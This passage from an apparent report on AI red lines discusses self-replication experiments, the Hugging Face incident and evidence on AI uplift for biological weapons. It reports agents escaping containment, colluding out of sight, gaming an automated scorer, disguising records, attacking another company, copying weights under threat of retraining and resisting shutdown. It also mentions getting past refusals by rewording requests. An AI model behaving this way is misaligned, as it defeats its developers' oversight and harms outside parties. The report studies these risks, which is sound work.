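| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the best systems would probably score higher now. In a separate demonstration, the small Qwen model copied itself from a computer in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy launched the next attack, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

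The percentages depend on whether refusals count as failures. GPT-5.4 declined the task in more than half of its runs, and counting those runs as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. A skeptical developer may reasonably count them that way, because refusals are one of the protections a company builds in. But Air and colleagues found that they could often get past a refusal by describing the task differently, and anyone with an open model's weights can train the refusals away.

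The Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves. They had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model that the researchers had supplied. For these models, the experiment tested whether they could obtain a computer and start a copy, but not whether they could steal the weights or survive a shutdown. The researchers also made obtaining a computer easy. They told the agents which computer to attack, gave it suitable chips and a simple security flaw, and left out the monitoring that a real company would have. They expect that finding exposed machines with the right chips would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

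In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said in the same article that the world was quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the size of modern models was the bigger obstacle, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably attract attention. One considered replication infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos.

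Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at organizations that work with AI. They add that each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need days to detect an intrusion, and they expect smaller models to keep improving. This is a good answer for small open models, which can already run on a single chip, but it is less convincing for the most capable systems, which need far more hardware and whose weights are much harder to steal.

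An agent may not need to steal its weights if it can run unnoticed on its developer's own computers. METR studied this possibility with access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find and remove it. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

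Agents could plausibly start such a deployment but couldn't protect it. An alarmed developer will focus on the first point and a skeptical one on the second. METR's access makes its judgment more informative than most laboratory tests, but the companies had some influence over the result. They could withdraw without explanation and redact private information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

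### Whether a system would try

These success rates don't measure whether an AI system would copy itself without being told to. Air and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In another study they cite, more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

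*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that adds the threat of shutdown. An agent has to keep a service running while an automated process periodically removes parts of it. If the agent copies itself to other machines, that might be the start of a dangerous habit or a sensible way to do the job the researchers assigned.

The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, has reported no spontaneous attempts by models to copy themselves in its evaluations, even though their success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A skeptical developer can conclude that models copy themselves only when researchers give them a reason to. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting drive to replicate, but worry that companies are training agents to pursue longer-term goals, because an agent is more likely to finish a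 long task if nobody shuts it down.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, providing evidence from outside a controlled experiment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that the company was testing with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to cooperate. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. An internal team had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how serious those signs were.

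Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents joined the unauthorized communication and 700 of them worked on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They had already found a way to work out the test's answers and were mostly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. Some also disguised records of their actions.

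The agents therefore obtained computing power that nobody had authorized them to use. In early July, OpenAI tried to stop them by rebuilding the affected system, which erased their messages. Within days, the agents had restored their communication and internet access. But neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators reported that the agents had taken the model's weights or started an independent copy.

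The investigation could not entirely rule out that the agents had copied out their own weights, because it covered activity only up to July 13, and the agents gained control of OpenAI's research computers between July 13 and July 19. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, argued that the public evidence was consistent with such copying. He doubted that it had happened, because he thought the consequences would already be obvious.

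Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In late August she thought agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company within six months, and that a takeover could plausibly follow. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was most worried by the cooperation, because AI systems may be able to coordinate better and faster than people. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

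Skeptical readers mostly blamed OpenAI. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, argued that the agents had done the kind of hacking the test was designed to bring out, and that the real problem was the company's sloppiness. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She thought talk of autonomous machines let OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising its models' power. Lawfare also criticized OpenAI's account, noting that the company's disclosure did not describe negligence or a badly configured test environment.

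*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a similar disagreement over the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said the system had done what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, not that the model had developed malicious goals. Both spoke the day after the disclosure, before the public knew how many agents had cooperated or that some had disguised their actions.

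Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack might be unauthorized and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. Still, a skeptical developer can find support in OpenAI's own account. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. The company also found that its existing monitoring, which was not running during the original test, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

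An alarmed developer can accept those findings and still conclude that it should not be building such agents yet, because one of the world's leading AI companies had these protections and did not use them. Another developer can respond to the same incident by building better barriers.

### How companies' own rules treat replication

Developers could reduce this ambiguity by stating in advance, in their safety frameworks, which result requires action. In 2024, Pan and colleagues observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated self-replication as one of the most serious risks in their evaluation guidelines. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have since given it a smaller role.

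Anthropic's original framework listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter level of protection. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and version 3.0, published in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI moved replication from the categories it tracks to a research category, where a worrying result no longer delays a release.

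Some readers will be alarmed that two companies relaxed their rules on self-replication just as their models were getting much better at copying themselves. The change may also be reasonable. Copying is most dangerous when an agent can also break into computers or evade its developers, so a company might prefer to set thresholds for those abilities. Either way, an enforceable red line on replication would now require more of both companies than their own replication thresholds do.

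OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability, but that rule can still leave borderline cases. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a model meets the standard if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Some safety experts thought the July attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached it. But a skeptical developer could ask whether a few successful intrusions show that the models can exploit "many" systems, or whether Hugging Face's servers were "hardened" and "critical".

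In July, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing the incident. By late August it had restricted the research model and paused some training, and it wrote that its forthcoming Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities".

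## Why does the evidence on AI help with weapons leave room for disagreement?

OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened their rules on replication, but both still treat help with biological weapons as a reason for strict safeguards. The evidence on weapons is no easier to interpret than the evidence on replication. How much an AI system helps someone build a weapon depends partly on what that person could do without it, so researchers cannot measure the effect by examining the system alone. They also cannot learn much from counting real attacks, because bioterrorism is very rare.

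Researchers use three indirect methods to estimate how much AI helps with weapons. Knowledge tests compare a model's answers with those of experts. In expert red-teaming, people play the part of an attacker and specialists judge how much the model helped. Controlled trials randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. A real attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out and can get the materials, do the laboratory work and avoid the police, and none of the three methods covers all of that.

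### Test scores

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, measures skill at fixing experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Scientists usually learn to troubleshoot from colleagues and their own failures, so the result worried people who had expected inexperience to stop most would-be attackers.

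Other tests are less informative. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, points out that part of a popular biology benchmark tests whether models can find errors that its designers planted in published protocols. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Epoch AI also thinks many questions on another benchmark resemble a science quiz more than real work.

Developers have made their tests more like real research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which OpenAI's newest model has to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments. In another, an outside company had the model carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. But a simulation can't show whether the work would succeed in a real laboratory.

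Even a perfect score on a test of weapons-related knowledge would not show that a model could help a novice build a weapon. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and may fail to carry out a correct one.

### Attack plans on paper

Red-team studies can test whether AI helps people plan an attack. In a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, 36 people planned biological attacks, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. The study found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their plans. The result was reassuring at the time, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect, and the participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

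OpenAI ran a larger trial the same year, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. The biologists who were given AI used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with AI scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with AI scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Anthropic has since found larger effects. In a 2025 trial, PhD-level experts using Claude Opus 4.5 did nearly twice as well on a virus-related planning task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, biologists with access to AI scored an average of 64%, compared with 37% for the internet-only group, a statistically significant difference. But the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

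An alarmed developer can point to the rise in scores, and a skeptical one to the flaws that remained in every plan. Both are judging written plans, and these studies don't show whether the people who wrote them could have carried them out, or whether they would have found and corrected the flaws along the way.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with their safety filters turned off.

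Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The AI group did better by other measures. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI hindering people slightly, making no difference or helping substantially.

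The range is so wide partly because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. They supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

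A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also found no significant difference, but it had only ten novices, so it was very unlikely to detect one.

Results are very different when the work is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from this contrast that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

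One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and that is hard to convey in text. If this is the main obstacle, better chatbots may not help novices much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice was also to blame. With colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, they re-examined the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations with AI.

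A reanalysis focused on one task that began with a decision people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having decided correctly, only 12 of whom finished the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But their notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could work. That would put the success rate for the hands-on part at up to 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

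The people who chose correctly may also have been the most skilled, so the others might not have done as well with better advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and expect future trials to find more uplift. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with current models to test that prediction.

Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience offers much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site results offer some support to both sides. More than nine in ten novices failed despite having a good laboratory and eight weeks to practice, but about one in 15 succeeded without any AI.

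Agents may also make trials of chatbots less relevant. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using the same models, because the novices did not make full use of them. An agent that does the computer work itself would avoid some of that loss in performance. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a team at RAND is studying how much agents could reduce the expertise needed to make a biological weapon.

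### From uplift to risk

Even if everyone agreed on how much AI helps, they would still need to estimate how much more likely that help makes an attack. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a model to estimate this for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The model covers only lone attackers and very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic.

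The model starts with the number of people at different levels of education. It then estimates what share could make a suitable virus, what share would get past practical obstacles such as the police, and what share would try in a given year. The last two estimates are the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20%, and the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then supposes that AI crosses two thresholds by enabling an additional 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a complex virus and by helping people write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. The number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, assuming nobody adds new safeguards. The risk grows by a smaller factor than the number of capable people because Righetti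 assumes most of the newcomers are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with PhDs.

If the annual risk of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, the chance of at least one in a decade rises from about 1.5% to nearly 10%. Righetti estimates that the increase amounts to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But this figure is an average over many years with no deaths and a few years with an enormous epidemic.

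Righetti's 90% range for the higher estimate is very wide, from 0.15% to 13% a year. Because the model multiplies its estimates together, someone who thinks people are ten times less likely to attempt an attack will get a risk ten times lower. Hardly anyone has ever tried, so there is little evidence on how likely an attempt is.

Forecasters have made similar estimates under different conditions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, deliberately or by accident. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the median expert's answers. The institute later surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial, and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes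 that survey.

| Who made the estimate | Event | Supposed change in AI | Annual chance before | Annual chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic from a lone attacker | 10% more science graduates can make a complex virus, and AI helps plan attacks | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers (median) | Same | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Experts surveyed in 2025 (median) | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | Several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
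| Forecasters surveyed about the trial (median) | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 25% of novices with AI succeed in a repeat of the trial, against 5% without it | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The median estimates are surprisingly close, but they depend on different conditions. The experts surveyed in 2025 were partly responding to a hypothetical test score. By that standard, o3 was already close to a dangerous level in early 2025, although outscoring 94% of individual virologists is not quite the same as matching the best team. Righetti's condition is a benefit of ten percentage points in a laboratory trial. In the Active Site trial, participants with o3 and other leading models did slightly worse than those without them. Those results are hard to reconcile with a true benefit of more than about seven percentage points, which falls short of Righetti's condition.

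Two developers could therefore disagree about whether the same AI model has increased the risk several times over or hardly at all, depending on whether they trust the test or the trial. Righetti built the GovAI model and also helped run the Active Site trial, so the contrast does not come from rival research groups.

Better evidence can reduce this kind of disagreement. Before the trial ended, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed, and the median virologist expected 40%. After learning that 5.2% had succeeded, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed noticeably.

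The debates about extinction in 2022 and 2023 had not brought people's views closer together in this way. One reason may be that these forecasters had a new experimental result to consider, though they also saw one another's forecasts. Their estimates varied widely in the first survey, with a quarter of participants putting the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter putting it at 1% or higher.

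### Anthropic's five cases

Trials with volunteers cannot show who would misuse AI in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence on this from activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases involved biological research that could have supported weapons development. McPhillips reports for CNN that they included work on infectious diseases such as bird flu and on new toxins. The users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their research. In one 30-day period, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity.

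Anthropic does not know whether any of these people wanted to make a weapon. Vaccine research can look much like weapons research, and Anthropic said it had erred on the side of caution, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Anthropic did not name the researchers or their institutions, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, so outsiders can't easily check its judgment.

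The cases also don't measure uplift, or how much Claude added to what the users could do alone. The users appear to have been working scientists, who might have managed without it, whereas the laboratory trials tested novices. None of the five cases involved Anthropic's most capable models. But Anthropic's wording has become less reassuring. In a passage quoted by WDBO, it wrote that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain". Despite this uncertainty, it has restricted many biological questions in its newer models.

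Specialists reacted differently. The physician and epidemiologist Céline Gounder wrote that she was "very, very worried". In *Anthropic report* (2026), she emphasized that Anthropic had blocked the users voluntarily and that no law required it to. US Representative Greg Casar made the same complaint, telling Common Dreams that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

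*AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing protections sufficient. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether the industry's wider warnings about human extinction were accurate or a way to raise the companies' value. She said she didn't know but guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

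A skeptical developer can accept everything in Anthropic's account and conclude that the safeguards worked. But Anthropic can report only what it detected. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* points out that in one of the five cases, Claude gave the user information because the research appeared intended to weaken a pathogen. The company's filters did not block that information.

### Whether anyone would use the weapon

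James Lewis doubts that biological weapons are attractive. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) argues that they are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side. AI can help people design more sophisticated weapons, Lewis writes, but it does not remove these problems. In Righetti's model, this implies that few capable people would try and few attempts would succeed.

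The argument works better for governments than for individuals. An army needs a weapon it can aim, but someone who wants to start an epidemic may not care whom it infects. Lewis also plays down past attacks. He mentions only those on a salad bar and a subway car, and leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

In the same essay, Lewis argues that an international agreement on AI and biological weapons is unrealistic. Governments would first have to see the threat in the same way, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, then agree that they needed to deal with it, and keep the number of countries negotiating small. He thinks China believes it can manage the risk without pausing development, and might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. Inspectors would also struggle, because the equipment has so many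 innocent uses that negotiators in earlier decades considered restrictions on breweries.

If Lewis is right, the disagreement that makes a red line useful could also prevent governments from agreeing on one. But only the governments would need to share a view of the threat, since an alarmed government can regulate a skeptical developer. Governments could also supplement an existing treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei proposed to the Security Council, would do this.

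Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, worries more about governments than Lewis does. A government's interest in biological weapons depends on its wider strategy, and leaders often act on what they think a rival can do. American politicians and AI executives have said that AI may become immensely powerful and that China should not share in that power. Chinese leaders could take that as a threat and reconsider whether the United States wants biological weapons. Any precautions they took might then alarm American leaders.

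Paxton presents this as a possibility, not as something that has happened. If he is right, trials of novices miss an important part of the danger. A finding that chatbots barely help beginners would not reassure a government that suspects its rival secretly has better models. Righetti's estimates also leave out this risk, because they cover only individuals and small groups.

### What counts as crossing the line

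A developer still has to decide whether a model has reached its threshold, and the wording of the threshold can matter as much as the test result. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological or chemical weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, an independent summary of the company's policy, Anthropic concluded in 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had probably crossed that threshold. The company still called the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". A skeptic could therefore agree that a model has crossed the threshold and still doubt that the risk of catastrophe is high.

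OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models would soon be able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". In its framework from the same year, Meta reserved the highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. The red line proposed in Beijing concerns systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.

In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 science graduates in each group, 4% of those without AI succeed in making a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, compared with 10% of those with AI. The groups are large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

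| Wording | Does the result meet it? |
|---|---|
| Meaningfully helps novices create known threats (OpenAI) | Probably, since more than twice as many people succeed |
| Significantly helps people make or obtain weapons and deploy them (Anthropic) | Unclear, since nobody tested deployment |
| Enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus, and helps plan attacks (Righetti) | No, since the increase is 6 percentage points |
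| Substantially helps people design weapons (Beijing statement) | Unclear, since the participants copied a known virus and designed nothing |
| Uniquely enables an attack (Meta, 2025) | No, since some people succeed without AI |

Only Righetti's wording includes a number. Developers can argue about whether an increase from 4% to 10% is "significant" or "meaningful". A fixed number would end that argument, but it could be wrong. An increase of 6 percentage points among 20 million graduates, roughly the number in Righetti's model, would add 1.2 million people who could make a virus.

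The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. If they have only a search engine, a new model may look very helpful. If they can use last year's chatbots, the same model may seem to add little, even though AI as a whole has made the task much easier. The word "uniquely" makes this problem worse, because once one company has released a model that can help with an attack, a second company can release an equally capable one and truthfully say that it does not uniquely enable the attack.

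## Why can the most optimistic developer set the risk for everyone?

Suppose five developers have similar models that might help a novice make a virus, and all five have ambiguous test results. Four withhold their models, but the fifth finds its results reassuring and publishes its model's weights. From then on, anyone can get whatever help the model provides, despite the other four developers' caution.

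Probability theory gives a reason to suspect, though not proof, that the fifth developer was too optimistic. When several people could each take a risky step alone, whoever takes it has probably overestimated its value, even if they are all sensible and well-meaning.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of actors who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them could take a step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and the effects would be the same whoever took it. Each actor estimates the step's total benefits minus its total harms, and acts if the result is above zero. Because the estimates contain random errors and a single positive estimate is enough for the step to happen, such groups tend to take risky steps too often, which is called the unilateralist's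 curse.

Suppose that the true value is negative, so nobody should act. If a is the chance that one actor errs into acting, each actor holds back with probability 1 − a. If the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability (1 − a)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^N

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an actor takes the harmful step only when its error is greater than +1. This happens about 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one takes the step is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%.

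| Actors able to take the step | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

No actor in this example is biased toward optimism, and each judges correctly five times out of six. The average of the five estimates would usually be close to −1, which would give everyone a reason to stop. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is typically about 1.16 above the true value. The most optimistic actor will therefore value this harmful step at about +0.16 on average.

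Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. When several companies bid for something of uncertain value, the one that overestimates the value most tends to win and pay too much. But the winner of an auction loses its own money, while an actor who takes a harmful step alone may hurt everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but did not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

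The redundancy argument relies on developers' shared wish to avoid catastrophe. In this model, all developers fully share that wish, yet when there are five or more, it is more likely than not that at least one takes the harmful step. The curse can also arise without competition, though competition could make it worse. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of a race to the bottom on safety. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the actors most worried about a rival's weak safeguards have the strongest reason to race.

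The model fits the release of an AI system's weights well, because nobody can recall the copies. It fits less well when a developer keeps the system on its own servers, where good monitoring could make the same capability safer than it would be at another company. The number of developers that act may also matter. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) considers an extreme case in which the danger is entirely shared, so a second developer that starts building self-improving AI adds nothing to the risk the first created. If each developer's system could instead fail in its own way, every additional one would add to the danger.

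### Votes, vetoes and bans

One remedy is to make the decision collective. If three of the five actors must agree before anyone acts, the chance of taking the harmful step falls from 58% to about 3%. Stricter rules reduce that chance further, but they also block useful steps. The table compares the harmful step with a useful one whose true value is +1.

| Rule | Harmful step (−1) goes ahead | Useful step (+1) goes ahead |
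|---|---|---|
| Any one of five may act | 58% | 99.99% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |
| Flat ban | 0% | 0% |

The ban prevents useful steps as well as harmful ones, so its average gain is zero. If harmful and useful steps were equally common, the three-of-five vote would produce an average gain of 0.47 per proposed step, while letting anyone act and requiring unanimity would each produce 0.21. On these figures, letting anyone act is better than a ban, even with the unilateralist's curse.

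A catastrophe changes this comparison because the harm can be much larger than the benefit. If the actors misjudge steps as often as before, a ban beats letting anyone act once a harmful step does about 1.7 times as much damage as a useful step does good. It beats the three-of-five vote once the harm is more than 31 times the benefit. A step that could kill millions of people might easily exceed that ratio, but many capabilities that worry developers probably do not. The case for a flat ban is therefore much stronger for a few extreme steps than for everything that looks suspicious.

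Requiring unanimous approval looks better than a ban until the harm is about 4,200 times the benefit. This threshold is not reassuring, because it assumes that the five companies' judgments are fully independent. If all five missed the same danger, they could all approve something disastrous.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. When all five must agree, the most pessimistic actor decides, and the group rejects the useful step 58% of the time. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) similarly finds that in organizations, unanimity amplifies members' negative judgments and weakens their positive ones, while letting any one member approve does the reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point to the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution, and to treaties that take effect only once every signatory ratifies them. A treaty on AI red lines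 could have the same problem if the government least worried about AI blocked a rule meant for the least worried developer.

### Shared mistakes and the meaning of restraint

Real developers' errors are correlated because developers use many of the same tests, hire from the same universities and read one another's reports. If a popular benchmark misses a dangerous ability, they may all miss it.

The curse is weaker when the actors share errors. If half of the variance in each actor's error comes from a source common to all five, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step falls from 58% to about 41%. If their errors are identical, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single actor. A vote also helps less when the actors haven't reached their views separately. With a three-of-five vote, the harmful step goes ahead 3% of the time if errors are independent, about 11% if half of the variance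 is shared, and 16% if errors are identical.

Actors could also learn from one another's restraint. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the fact that an actor's choice makes a difference only when nobody else has acted. If the others are following their own judgments, they must all have considered the step harmful. An actor that is no better informed should conclude that it has probably missed something, and hold back too.

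But if every actor reasons this way, they all hold back whatever they privately think. No one can then learn anything from the others' restraint, so each has reason to trust its own judgment again. The post resolves this by having each actor act on a favorable judgment only some of the time, which is about 15% of the time for 15 actors whose judgments are right 75% of the time. They then take a harmful step about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own judgment, and miss a useful step about 18% of the time. A majority vote would cut both kinds of mistake to about 2%.

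Bostrom and colleagues suggest a simpler adjustment in which each actor requires a higher estimate before acting. In their calculation, each should require an estimate above 0.54 when there are two actors and above 1 when there are four. With four actors, the higher threshold lowers the chance of taking the harmful step from 50% to about 9%, while the useful step still goes ahead about 94% of the time.

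Either approach requires a developer to know roughly how many others could take the step and why they haven't. A rival might be holding back because it fears the danger, or because it is short of computing power or a month behind schedule, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

### How people behave when they can act alone

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make these adjustments. In one of its examples, a single research team synthesized the horsepox virus and published the genome, although other researchers might have refrained because of the biosecurity risk.

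The eight experiments had 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges took part in scenario-based studies, and members of the public played economic games. As in the theoretical model, everyone who could bring about an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

Participants made two opposite mistakes. They often acted when a step looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also sometimes declined steps that looked worthwhile, to avoid being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome. The first mistake usually had the larger effect, so people acted too often. The second reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

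In one of the games, a group had to find a prize in one of two boxes. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of that experiment, sets out the rules. The group had to open box B if any member chose it, and otherwise opened box A. Each member received a private clue with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%, and had to decide how reliable a clue would need to be before acting on it.

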